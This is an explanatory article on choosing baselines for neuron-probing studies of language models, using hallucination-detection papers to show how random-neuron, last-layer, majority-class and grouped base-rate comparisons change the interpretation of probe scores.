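# Baselines for neuron-probing studies: random neurons, last-layer neurons and majority-class predictors

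## What is a neuron-probing study, and why does it need baselines?

A neuron-probing study tests whether the activity of a few neurons in a neural network predicts some property of the network's input or output, such as whether a word is a verb or whether a language model has just stated something false. Researchers run the network on labelled examples, record the activity of its neurons, select a few and train a simple classifier on those alone. If the classifier predicts the label well, they report that they have found neurons for the property.

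A good score can have uninteresting causes, though. A baseline is a second predictor, built to measure how high a score one of these causes can produce by itself.

### Neurons and probes

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. A layer consists of attention, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, also called the MLP, which processes each position separately.

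The neurons of most recent studies sit inside the feed-forward block. The block expands its input $x_t$ at position $t$ into a longer hidden vector $z_t$ and then compresses that vector into an output $h_t$:

$$z_t = \phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x_t) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x_t, \qquad h_t = W_{\text{down}}\,z_t$$

The three $W$ matrices hold learned numbers, $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear activation function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of $z_t$. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 in all, according to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026).

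The activation function acts on each coordinate separately, so single coordinates have some chance of meaning something by themselves, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) argue in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. This is a reason to look here rather than in the residual stream, which has no such favoured axes. Some researchers use the word "neuron" more broadly. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) counts any single output dimension of any component as a neuron, including the 768 outputs of a layer of BERT, an older language model. Two studies of "neurons" may therefore be about different objects.

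A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression. It multiplies each neuron's value by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Training changes only the probe's weights, not those of the network under study.

### One study from start to finish

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) claimed that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict whether the model's answer is a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement. Other groups have since reused the procedure, so it is a good example to examine closely.

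They started from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. The model answered each question ten times with random sampling. They kept a question only if all ten answers were right, or if all ten were wrong and the model never said it didn't know, and collected 1,000 examples of each kind. This filter removes lucky guesses, but it also removes every question the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the training examples are cleaner than the answers a detector would have to classify in practice. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that carried the factual claim and left out filler such as "The answer is".

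The next step turns neural activity into numbers for the probe. Raw activation can mislead, because $W_{\text{down}}$ may pass on very little of a highly active neuron. Gao and colleagues therefore used a contribution score called CETT. They silence every neuron in the block except neuron $j$, push what remains through $W_{\text{down}}$, and compare the length of the resulting vector $h_t^{(j)}$ with the length of the block's full output:

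$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert_2}{\lVert h_t \rVert_2} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\,\lVert w_j \rVert_2}{\lVert h_t \rVert_2}$$

Here $w_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$, and the second form follows because silencing keeps only one coordinate of $z_t$. The score discards the sign of the activation. The scores of all neurons do not add up to one, because contributions that point in opposite directions cancel in $h_t$, so CETT is a relative size rather than a share.

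For each response, they averaged the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens, giving two vectors. They labelled the answer-token vectors of false responses 1 and all other vectors 0, so that the probe would not pick out neurons that are active for any factual claim or for any text. (The printed labelling equation swaps true and false answers, but the surrounding text makes the intended labels clear.) The 2,000 responses yield 4,000 training vectors, of which 1,000 are positive, so the base rate is 25%.

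With hundreds of thousands of neurons and a few thousand examples, a great many weightings would fit the training data perfectly. A penalty decides between them. The probe's weights $\theta$ minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $p_i$ the probability that the probe assigns to label 1. The first sum grows with wrong predictions. The second, the L1 penalty, charges $\lambda$ for every unit of weight, and this rate stays the same however small the weight is. A neuron's weight therefore remains at exactly zero unless moving it improves the fit by more than $\lambda$ per unit. A squared (L2) penalty behaves differently: its rate fades to nothing near zero, so almost every neuron keeps some small weight. When two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop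 the other more or less arbitrarily, a weakness that Cavus and colleagues made the starting point of their critique.

The neurons that remain form the selected set, and their number is the budget, $k$. Gao and colleagues describe these neurons in one place as those with non-zero weights and in another as those with positive weights. The two counts differ if the probe gives any neuron a negative weight, which matters when drawing a random set of the same size.

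Such a study uses training data to fit the probe's weights, validation data to choose settings such as $\lambda$, and test data to compute the reported score. The test data should play no part in the fitting or the choice of settings. *H-Neurons* searched for the $\lambda$ that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's own TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. The budget therefore depends partly on how well the model still performs without those neurons.

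For the test, each model generated one new answer per question, and the researchers kept equal numbers of true and false answers. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (open-domain web questions), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NonExist, a set the researchers created about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine. They had trained the original probe only on TriviaQA. As a baseline, they trained a second probe on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the accuracy of both probes, in per cent, for three of the six models.

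| Model | Neurons given to the probe | Share of all neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | selected | 0.35‰ | 78.4 | 71.5 | 75.5 | 91.1 |
| | random | 0.35‰ | 61.7 | 56.1 | 59.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | selected | 0.10‰ | 76.9 | 70.7 | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| | random | 0.10‰ | 62.0 | 59.7 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | selected | 0.02‰ | 70.1 | 63.3 | 66.0 | 43.1 |
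| | random | 0.02‰ | 56.1 | 53.0 | 52.9 | 50.6 |

Mistral's selected neurons reach 78.4% accuracy on TriviaQA, while the same number of randomly chosen neurons reach 61.7%. A coin flip would score 50% on a balanced test set. Random neurons therefore account for 11.7 of the 28.4 points above chance, and selection accounts for the other 16.7. Without the random rows in the table, a reader would credit the selected neurons with all 28.4 points.

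Leaving out the baseline rows would also distort the comparison between columns. Mistral's best result is 91.1% on NonExist, but random neurons reach 80.9% there, so selection adds only 10.2 points, the smallest gain of the four. On the same questions, the Llama model scores 43.1% with selected neurons and 50.6% with random ones, which contradicts Gao and colleagues' statement that selected neurons do better across all models and settings.

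### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

An accuracy of 43.1% doesn't show what went wrong. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly, and it depends on the cutoff score above which the probe labels an answer false. The Llama probe may rank the invented-entity answers badly, or it may rank them well but with all their scores shifted to one side of the cutoff.

Other measures separate these cases. For example, suppose a probe gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, where a higher score means "more likely false". With a cutoff at 0.5, the probe labels three of the five correctly, an accuracy of 60%. A rule that ignores the scores and labels every answer true also gets 60%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy within each class. The probe labels one of the two false answers and two of the three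 true ones correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 58%, while the rule's is 50%. AUROC needs no cutoff, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. This holds in five of the six pairs here, so the probe's AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for chance.

AUROC and balanced accuracy can differ for the same probe. In one run by Cavus and colleagues, on NQ-Open with a medical variant of Gemma, a probe on two selected neurons had an AUROC of 0.612 but a balanced accuracy of 0.532, barely above chance.

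In the same paper, a "gap" with no named baseline leads to a mismatched comparison. On TriviaQA with Gemma 3 4B, Cavus and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.811 and a gap of 0.311, and conclude that their replication exceeds the original study's gap of 0.149. But 0.149 matches the difference in accuracy in the Gemma row above, which is 76.9% minus the 62.0% for random neurons. Their own 0.311 is an AUROC minus 0.5, the AUROC of a predictor that always names the most common class, so the two gaps differ in both measure and baseline.

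Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal on a balanced test set, which allows a fairer comparison between the replication and the original study. The replication then scores lower on TriviaQA (71.2% against 76.9%) and NQ-Open (62.9% against 70.7%). It scores much higher on BioASQ (91.6% against 71.0%), but Cavus and colleagues trained the probe on BioASQ itself, and the original study did not. They also used stricter labels and ended up with four to nine selected neurons on Gemma, where the original share of 0.10‰ implies about 35. It is therefore hard to call the replication a stronger result.

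The choice of test data alone can change a score substantially. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, applied a similar pipeline to five models and six subject areas, including law, finance and computer code. (Their version of CETT omits the division by $\lVert h_t \rVert_2$.) The average AUROC was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same area and 0.563 when they came from different areas.

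### Budgets and k-sparse probing

In *H-Neurons*, the penalty determines how many neurons the probe uses. An earlier form of the method sets a limit in advance. Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most $k$ non-zero weights, and varied $k$ from 256 down to 1. They trained the probes layer by layer in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features of text, such as "this passage is in French".

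Finding the best $k$ neurons is difficult because there are too many combinations to try. A layer of 10,240 neurons contains nearly $10^{18}$ different sets of five. Researchers therefore rank the neurons by a quick measure and keep the top $k$. One common measure is the difference between a neuron's average activation on positive and negative examples. Another is the size of its weight in an L1-penalised probe. Gurnee and colleagues also used a method that starts from a large set and repeatedly discards the neurons with the smallest weights, and, for small $k$, an exact search that can find a provably optimal set. Whichever method they used, they then trained a new logistic regression on the $k$ chosen neurons.

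When a study sets $k$ explicitly, readers can see how the score changes with it. A single score for a selected set is almost uninterpretable without the number of neurons in the set. For example, in the medical-hallucination experiments of *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), selected neurons beat random ones mainly below about 50 neurons, and the scores of the two kinds of set converged by about 300.

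### Three rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation for a neuron probe's high accuracy is that the labels are imbalanced. If 90% of a model's answers are true, a majority-class predictor, which always outputs the most common label, is 90% accurate without using any information about the model. Gao and colleagues used a test set with equal numbers of true and false answers, so this predictor would be only 50% accurate.

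A second possibility is that any neurons would work about as well as the selected ones. Many neurons in a trained network respond to related things, so a probe can make a fair prediction from a random collection of them. To measure this, researchers draw a random set of $k$ neurons from the same trained network and train a probe on it in the same way as on the selected set.

The answer may also be easy to read near the model's output. The last layer's output feeds directly into the choice of the next token, and it may already contain what the earlier layers computed about the question. The last-layer baseline is a probe on that layer, given either $k$ of its neurons or its whole output vector. If it does as well as the selected set, then searching through hundreds of thousands of neurons has not improved detection. This is plausible for hallucination, because earlier researchers had already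 detected it from a model's hidden states. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that work, but their detection table has no last-layer probe.

A study that passes one of these comparisons may still fail the others. For example, a probe that beats a coin flip on balanced data may do no better than a probe on randomly chosen neurons or on last-layer neurons.

### Earlier controls, 2018–2021

This part covers early work on small networks, where "neuron" means a dimension of a layer's output. But most of the current controls, and some of the mistakes, began with that work.

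In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) looked for neurons that encode grammar in translation and language models built before transformers became standard. Their majority baseline, which gave each word its most frequent tag, was hard to beat because it was right 84% to 93% of the time. Probes that used all the neurons usually beat it by a few percentage points or less, and they did worse than the baseline in two of twelve cases, both in French.

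They also compared the top-ranked neurons with the bottom-ranked ones in two ways. In the first, they trained a probe on all neurons and then set all but the top or bottom 10% of its inputs to zero. For English parts of speech in the translation model, accuracy was 69.8% with the top tenth and 15.8% with the bottom tenth. In the second, they trained a new probe on each tenth alone, and accuracy rose to 89.1% and 80.6%, narrowing the gap from 54 points to 8.5. The first comparison had mostly measured how much accuracy a probe loses when inputs it was trained to use are removed.

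*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) compares top-ranked neurons with bottom-ranked and random ones, keeping 20% of the neurons each time and zeroing the rest. On part-of-speech tagging with BERT, the top neurons scored 90.2% and the random ones 28.5%. On a harder task, labelling each word's syntactic role, the scores were 75.1% and 71.1%, and Durrani and colleagues concluded that the information was spread redundantly across the network. They did not retrain the probe on each subset, so the low random score for parts of speech probably exaggerates the advantage of the top neurons.

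Researchers in those years also worried that a probe might memorise the task and reveal little about the network. Sajjad and colleagues list two remedies in their survey: comparison with randomly initialised neurons, and control tasks, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. Neither remedy draws a random set of neurons from the trained network.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, then separated the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe, which earlier work had scored together. They paired two kinds of probe with seven rankings, one of them random, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In nearly half of the combinations, every proper ranking beat the random one. In most of the rest, one kind of probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the other kind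 did with its best neurons. A random baseline is therefore informative only if the random and selected neurons are tested with the same kind of probe, trained in the same way.

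## What does a majority-class predictor rule out?

A majority-class predictor's score is what class imbalance alone makes possible, so a probe that clearly beats it on new data has used some information from the network. The comparison does not show what that information is. A probe could beat the predictor by recognising which questions come from a hard dataset, without detecting whether any particular answer is false.

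### Its score on each measure

The classes are extremely imbalanced for Llama-3.1-8B on PubMedQA-artificial, a set of automatically generated biomedical questions. *Readable but Not Controllable* reports 89 hallucinations among the model's 4,992 answers, so the base rate, the share of examples with the label of interest, is 1.8%. The table shows how two rules that ignore the input would score on these answers. Recall is the share of false answers that a rule flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are false.

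| Measure | Rule: every answer is true | Rule: every answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0% | 100% |
| Precision | undefined | 1.8% |

A majority-class predictor always predicts the largest class, so its accuracy equals that class's share of the examples. With two classes, its balanced accuracy is 0.5 because it gets every example of one class right and every example of the other wrong. Its AUROC is also 0.5 because it gives every example the same score, and a tie between a positive and a negative example counts as half correct. A predictor that flags every example as positive has a precision equal to the base rate.

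A useful detector can even have lower accuracy than a useless one. Suppose a detector caught 80 of the 89 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 5% of the true answers. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.92, but its accuracy would be 94.9%, below the 98.2% for never flagging anything.

Precision needs a similar correction, because flagging every answer as a hallucination gives a precision equal to the hallucination rate. *Readable but Not Controllable* tests Llama and three medical models (BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B), and concludes that its detector performs best on Meditron and PMC-LLaMA. With the probes set to catch 90% of hallucinations, precision is 0.74 for those two models and 0.41 for Llama. But 56% of Meditron's answers and 57% of PMC-LLaMA's are hallucinations, compared with 21% of Llama's. The probe's precision is therefore about 1.3 times that of flagging everything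 for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, and about 2.0 times for Llama, which reverses the ranking.

The same is true of F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With a base rate of $\pi$, flagging everything gives an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained a probe to detect hallucinations from the hidden states of a model that reads another model's finished response. The probe's F1 was 0.763 on the whole test set, where 34.9% of responses were hallucinated, and about 0.40 on responses from two models that hallucinated roughly 10% of the time. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.52 on the whole test set and between 0.17 and 0.19 on those two models' responses, so much of the probe's drop may come from hallucinations being rarer there.

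### AUROC gaps and failed thresholds

All six gaps over the majority class in the detection table of Cavus and colleagues are simply the AUROC minus 0.5, like the 0.311 for TriviaQA discussed earlier. The subtraction would be the same if the largest class made up 50% of the data or 98%, so the gap adds nothing to the AUROC. (For a separate replicate run, they report an AUROC of 0.820 and a gap of 0.404. That gap is either an error or the result of some other calculation.)

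Balanced accuracy is a useful addition because, unlike AUROC, it depends on the probe's cutoff. Cavus and colleagues trained a probe on BioASQ and applied it to NQ-Open without retraining. The probe still ranked false answers above true ones more often than chance, with an AUROC of 0.646, but its balanced accuracy was 0.500, the same as a constant predictor's. The simplest explanation is that nearly all the scores had shifted to one side of the cutoff, so the probe gave almost every answer the same label. On TriviaQA, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.626 and a balanced accuracy of 0.502.

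A new cutoff might repair such a probe, but choosing one requires labelled examples from the new dataset. Gao and colleagues reported AUROC when they moved their probes from instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models, because activation sizes shift during tuning and they expected this to make the old cutoff unreliable. AUROC is a reasonable way to test whether the neurons still carry a signal, but a poor measure of how well the probe would work as a detector with its existing cutoff.

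### The NonExist column

Gao and colleagues' main detection table reports accuracy, so readers need the class shares in each test set to compare the results with a majority-class predictor. On NonExist, their set of questions about invented things, Llama-3.1-8B's selected neurons score 43.1%. This is worse than a majority-class predictor whatever the class balance, because with two classes that predictor is right at least half the time. The model's random neurons score 50.6%, which beats the predictor only if the larger class makes up less than 50.6% of the test set.

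The NonExist test set may not be balanced. Gao and colleagues write that they kept equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful responses "for each dataset", but the passage names only TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and they give no class shares for NonExist. Balance may have been hard to achieve there, because any confident answer about an invented medicine is a hallucination, and a faithful response presumably has to be a refusal or an admission of ignorance. A model that seldom does either would produce few faithful responses.

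The same uncertainty applies to the other models' results. Mistral-7B's random neurons score 80.9% on NonExist, but only 56% to 62% on the other three datasets. Refusals may look so different from answers that a probe can separate them using almost any neurons. Alternatively, about four-fifths of the test responses may belong to one class, which the probe nearly always predicts. Knowing the share of test responses in each class would help distinguish these explanations.

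Llama's result below 50% may also come from a badly placed cutoff. Only a quarter of the training vectors were labeled "false answer", so a probe with a weak signal would tend to classify most answers as true unless the training reweighted the classes.

### Probes trained on random vectors

Some studies replace the majority-class predictor with a probe that has to learn the class balance. *Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) studied sentence vectors from BERT and from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, on ten language tasks. One baseline assigned random labels to the test examples. The other was a probe trained on random vectors, from which it could learn only how common each class was.

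Each score is an average over 50 runs, and both baselines had an AUROC of about 0.50 on every task. The real vectors usually scored far higher. One exception was the task of detecting whether two neighbouring words had swapped places, where GloVe's AUROC was 0.502, statistically indistinguishable from the baselines.

On AUROC, then, this baseline scores the same as a constant predictor. It can still help check the code, because a score well above 0.5 would suggest that labels have leaked into the inputs. On accuracy, it can be too easy to beat. A probe that has fitted noise may scatter its predictions across the classes, and if it labels answers false at random at the base rate $\pi$, its expected accuracy is $\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2$. For Llama's medical answers combined, $\pi$ is 0.208, so this expected accuracy is 67%, compared with 79% for the majority-class predictor.

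The random vectors must also share nothing with the originals. In another test, Klubička and Kelleher replaced every coordinate with noise but kept each vector's original length. BERT's AUROC on the swapped-word task was 0.556, so length alone carried some information about the answer. Random neurons are a different control, because their activations come from the trained network. Papers that report a "random baseline" may mean either random vectors or random neurons.

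Shuffling the labels is a related check. For each AUROC above 0.85, *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, shuffled the test labels 30 times and scored the probe against each shuffle. It took a mean near 0.50 as confirmation that class imbalance had not produced the signal. But the expected AUROC after shuffling is 0.5 for any probe and any class balance, so the check could hardly have failed.

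### When groups have different base rates

Class imbalance within a single dataset does not affect AUROC, but pooling datasets with different base rates can inflate it. A grouped base-rate predictor measures this effect by giving every example the hallucination rate of its source dataset. It cannot tell true answers from false ones within a dataset, but it ranks examples from harder datasets higher.

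*Readable but Not Controllable* gives the counts needed to build a majority-class predictor. Each cell shows the number of hallucinations, the number of answers and the base rate.

| Dataset | BioMistral-7B | Meditron-7B | PMC-LLaMA-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (entrance exams) | 3,035 / 4,944 (61.4%) | 3,549 / 4,995 (71.1%) | 3,564 / 5,000 (71.3%) | 1,120 / 5,000 (22.4%) |
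| MedQA-USMLE (licensing exams) | 5,835 / 10,174 (57.4%) | 7,548 / 10,177 (74.2%) | 7,596 / 10,177 (74.6%) | 2,987 / 10,177 (29.4%) |
| PubMedQA-labeled | 283 / 972 (29.1%) | 325 / 930 (34.9%) | 370 / 847 (43.7%) | 207 / 1,000 (20.7%) |
| PubMedQA-artificial | 221 / 4,918 (4.5%) | 225 / 4,810 (4.7%) | 340 / 4,693 (7.2%) | 89 / 4,992 (1.8%) |
| Sum | 9,374 / 21,008 (44.6%) | 11,647 / 20,912 (55.7%) | 11,870 / 20,717 (57.3%) | 4,403 / 21,169 (20.8%) |

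The base rates in the bottom row match those printed beside the paper's main AUROC scores, so those scores pool all four datasets.

The paper does not report a grouped predictor, and the following calculation is not in it. BioMistral has 9,374 false answers and 11,634 true ones, and AUROC compares every false answer with every true one. Under the grouped predictor, a false MedMCQA answer beats the 9,725 true answers in the three datasets with lower rates. It also ties with the 1,909 true answers in MedMCQA, which count half. Doing the same for the other datasets gives

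$$\frac{3035\,(9725+954.5)+5835\,(5386+2169.5)+283\,(4697+344.5)+221\,(0+2348.5)}{9374\times 11634}\approx 0.72$$

The next table repeats the calculation for all four models. The last two columns show the paper's results for probes trained and tested within a single exam dataset.

| Model | Grouped predictor, AUROC | Pooled probe, AUROC | Probe within MedMCQA | Probe within MedQA-USMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
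| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.661 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.796 | 0.612 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.767 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.785 |

For PMC-LLaMA, the name of the dataset predicts hallucination almost as well as the probe does. The two exam datasets account for 73% of its answers, and within them the probe's AUROC is only about 0.6. Flagging every exam answer and nothing else would catch 94% of PMC-LLaMA's hallucinations with a precision of 0.735, while the probe catches 90% with a precision of 0.738. Llama's probe, by contrast, beats the grouped predictor by about 0.20 and works well within both exam datasets.

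The paper's comparison of selected and random neurons uses the same pooled data, so for the medical models, both may score well partly because they can be used to identify which dataset an example came from.

But a strong grouped predictor does not prove that a probe relies on group differences. In the test set that Rathmayr and colleagues used, six models wrote the responses, with hallucination rates from 9.3% to 55.8%. By the same arithmetic, scoring each response by the hallucination rate of the model that wrote it gives an AUROC of 0.72. Their probe's average AUROC within the six groups was 0.857, only 0.037 below its AUROC of 0.894 on the pooled responses. The probe's score minus the grouped predictor's is therefore not a valid measure of real detection. The probe's scores within each group are better evidence.

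Researchers can also remove the base-rate differences before testing by sampling equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers from each dataset, as *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) did. The grouped predictor then gives every example the same score, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. But balancing discards data, and would leave only 178 of Llama's 4,992 answers to PubMedQA-artificial. To keep all the data, researchers can instead shuffle the labels within each dataset and score the probe again. The shuffle preserves each dataset's base rate, so if the AUROC averages above 0.5 across repeated shuffles, the excess comes from differences between datasets.

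### Groups inside a single dataset

Base rates can also vary within a dataset, by subject or by type of question. For instance, a yes-or-no question is easier to answer correctly by luck than an open one. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a predictor can do using such differences. They gave each question to a separate text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier never saw Llama's activations or its answer, but its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

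Seo and colleagues argue that label imbalance does not fully explain their classifier's accuracy, because it exceeds the share of correct answers in every dataset. However, correct answers are the smaller class in four of the six datasets, and the accuracy should be compared with the share of the larger class. On Explain, a dataset with long answers, the classifier's accuracy is 65.7%, below the 68.4% achieved by always predicting the larger class. Its AUROC there is 0.694, so the question still helps to rank the answers.

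The highest question-only AUROC, 0.83, came from ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions labelled by subject. When Seo and colleagues put different subjects in the training and test data, it fell to 0.58, and the AUROC of a probe on Llama's hidden states fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Much of the probe's original score seems to have come from identifying subjects Llama was bad at, although the probe still clearly beat the question-only classifier. In *PARALLAX*, some detectors had no clear lead over a baseline that used only text embeddings. One method scored below that baseline on two datasets despite an AUROC above 0.85.

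## What does a random set of neurons control for, and where should it be drawn from?

A random set comes from the same trained network as the selected set, so it can carry the same cues to the dataset, the subject or the type of question. Comparing the two sets therefore tests a narrow hypothesis: the choice of neurons adds nothing beyond their number. Let $A(S)$ be the test score of a probe trained on the selected set $S$ of $k$ neurons, and let $R$ be a random set of $k$ neurons. The gain from selection is

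$$G = A(S) - \mathbb{E}[A(R)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible random sets. If the hypothesis is true, $A(S)$ falls within the ordinary spread of random scores.

A gain of zero is compatible with an excellent detector. It means only that other neurons would have done equally well.

### What has to stay equal

Gao and colleagues mention matching only the number of neurons in their random baseline. Any other difference between the two probes also contributes to $G$.

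The two sets each need a newly trained probe of the same type. A study that selects neurons with an L1-penalised probe should discard that probe's weights and fit a new probe on each set, because the original weights were fitted to all the neurons at once and the penalty shrank them.

Feature scaling matters because penalties depend on units. Suppose neuron $j$ has standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and weight $\theta_j$, with an L2 penalty of $\theta_j^2$. If we divide the neuron's values by $\sigma_j$, the equivalent weight is $\varphi_j = \sigma_j\theta_j$, and the original penalty equals $\varphi_j^2/\sigma_j^2$. A neuron with a tenth of the spread therefore has a hundred times the penalty for the same influence on the prediction. If the selected neurons vary more than the random ones, the same penalty setting penalises the random ones more heavily for the same influence. *Readable but Not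 Controllable* avoids this by standardising every neuron before fitting the probe.

Even with standardised features, the best penalty strength may differ between sets, so every set must also be tuned equally. Researchers can run the same search for every set or fix the settings in advance. Searching only for the selected set's best settings gives it an advantage unrelated to its neurons.

The token position can shift scores by as much as neuron selection does. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Readable but Not Controllable* reports a best AUROC of 0.843 with activations from the prompt and 0.863 with activations from the start of generation. In the paper's summary comparison, selected neurons score only 0.002 to 0.013 higher than random neurons.

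Finally, both probes need the same training, validation and test examples.

### Random neurons, untrained networks and random vectors

Besides random neurons and random vectors, researchers also use the word "random" for an untrained network. The three controls answer different questions.

| Control | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons of the trained network | training, architecture and input text | Does it matter which neurons the probe gets? |
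| Neurons of an untrained network | architecture and input text | Does the signal depend on training? |
| Random vectors | only the labels and class sizes | Does the probe beat chance with no information about the input? |

To build an untrained control, researchers reset a network's parameters to random values, run the same text through it and train the same probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) did this with GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million parameters. The paper's reasoning is that probing aims to find what a network learned in pretraining, so an ideal probe should score low on the reset version.

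A probe on an untrained network often scores well above chance, because random layers mix the input without erasing it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) shows that the layers of a small network for recognising handwritten digits gave a probe useful features before any training.

How much training improves probe performance depends on the task. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes on an untrained model did significantly worse than probes on the trained one, averaged over 247 grammatical tasks. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found almost no difference in a network that builds molecules. Probes on the untrained version scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained one for every chemical property, and the scores for drug-likeness were 0.581 and 0.586. Training had clearly changed the network,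 since only the trained version could generate good molecules, but the probes did not detect what it had learned.

Averages across layers can also mislead. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) probed for signs that a model had memorised a text. In the small model Pythia-70M, the average effect was 0.188 in the untrained network and 0.323 in the trained one, so the untrained network produced nearly three fifths of the effect. But the untrained effect peaked at the first layer and had vanished by the sixth, where the trained network still had an effect of 0.241.

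An untrained model's score may be a better reference point than 0.5 for claims about single dimensions. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for individual dimensions that respond to a recognisable kind of token. The average score was 0.60 to 0.68 in untrained versions of three models and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained versions. The paper attributes the untrained scores to similarities between the input tokens that survive random mixing.

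An untrained model cannot answer questions, so in a hallucination study the labels for an untrained-network control have to come from the trained model's answers. The control then measures how well the text alone predicts the trained model's mistakes, much like a question-only classifier. It also doesn't test whether the selected neurons are better than random ones, because both sets in a trained network could beat the untrained network by the same margin.

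### Drawing from all layers

The simplest pool contains every neuron in the network, each equally likely to be drawn. Comparing a selection method with this baseline measures the method's whole advantage, including any that comes from the layers it favours or the activity levels of the neurons it selects.

The selected neurons should normally stay in the pool, because the hypothesis being tested is that every set of $k$ neurons is equally good. The expected overlap between a selected set and a random one is $k^2/N$ for a pool of $N$ neurons. With 500 neurons from a layer of 14,336, that is about 17, too few to matter much. In the comparison by Durrani and colleagues, each set held 20% of the neurons, so a random set would contain about a fifth of the top-ranked ones. That overlap narrows the gap between the two sets. But if the top-ranked neurons are better, excluding them would leave a worse-than-average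 pool and exaggerate the gain.

### Matching the layers

A selected set may beat a uniform draw simply because it comes from better layers. To test this, researchers count the selected neurons in each layer and draw the same number at random from that layer. If $R_{\text{all}}$ is a uniform set and $R_{\text{layer}}$ a layer-matched one, the gain splits into two parts:

$$A(S)-\mathbb{E}[A(R_{\text{all}})] = \underbrace{A(S)-\mathbb{E}[A(R_{\text{layer}})]}_{\text{choice within layers}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(R_{\text{layer}})]-\mathbb{E}[A(R_{\text{all}})]}_{\text{choice of layers}}$$

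Suppose the selected set scores 0.80, random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer average 0.77, and random sets drawn uniformly from the whole network average 0.70. Choosing the layers accounts for 0.07 of the gain, and choosing neurons within them accounts for 0.03. A study that reports only the uniform comparison would present the full 0.10 as evidence that its particular neurons matter.

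*Readable but Not Controllable* measures only the effect of choosing neurons within a layer. It probes every layer, then draws both the selected and the random neurons from the layer that scores best. Both sets benefit from the choice of layer, so the difference between their scores doesn't include that benefit.

### Matching activity

Neurons within a layer also differ in how much their activity varies. A neuron that hardly changes across the dataset is nearly useless to a probe, even if it varies on other text. On balanced data, a neuron that is active on only 1% of answers has an AUROC of at most 0.51, even if those answers are all false. A selection method could therefore beat random neurons just by avoiding mostly inactive ones.

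To rule out this explanation, researchers can group each layer's neurons by firing rate (the share of examples on which a neuron is active) and draw each replacement from the same group as the neuron it replaces. In gated networks like those described earlier, activations are seldom exactly zero, so measuring firing rate requires an arbitrary cutoff. Matching neurons on variance doesn't require one.

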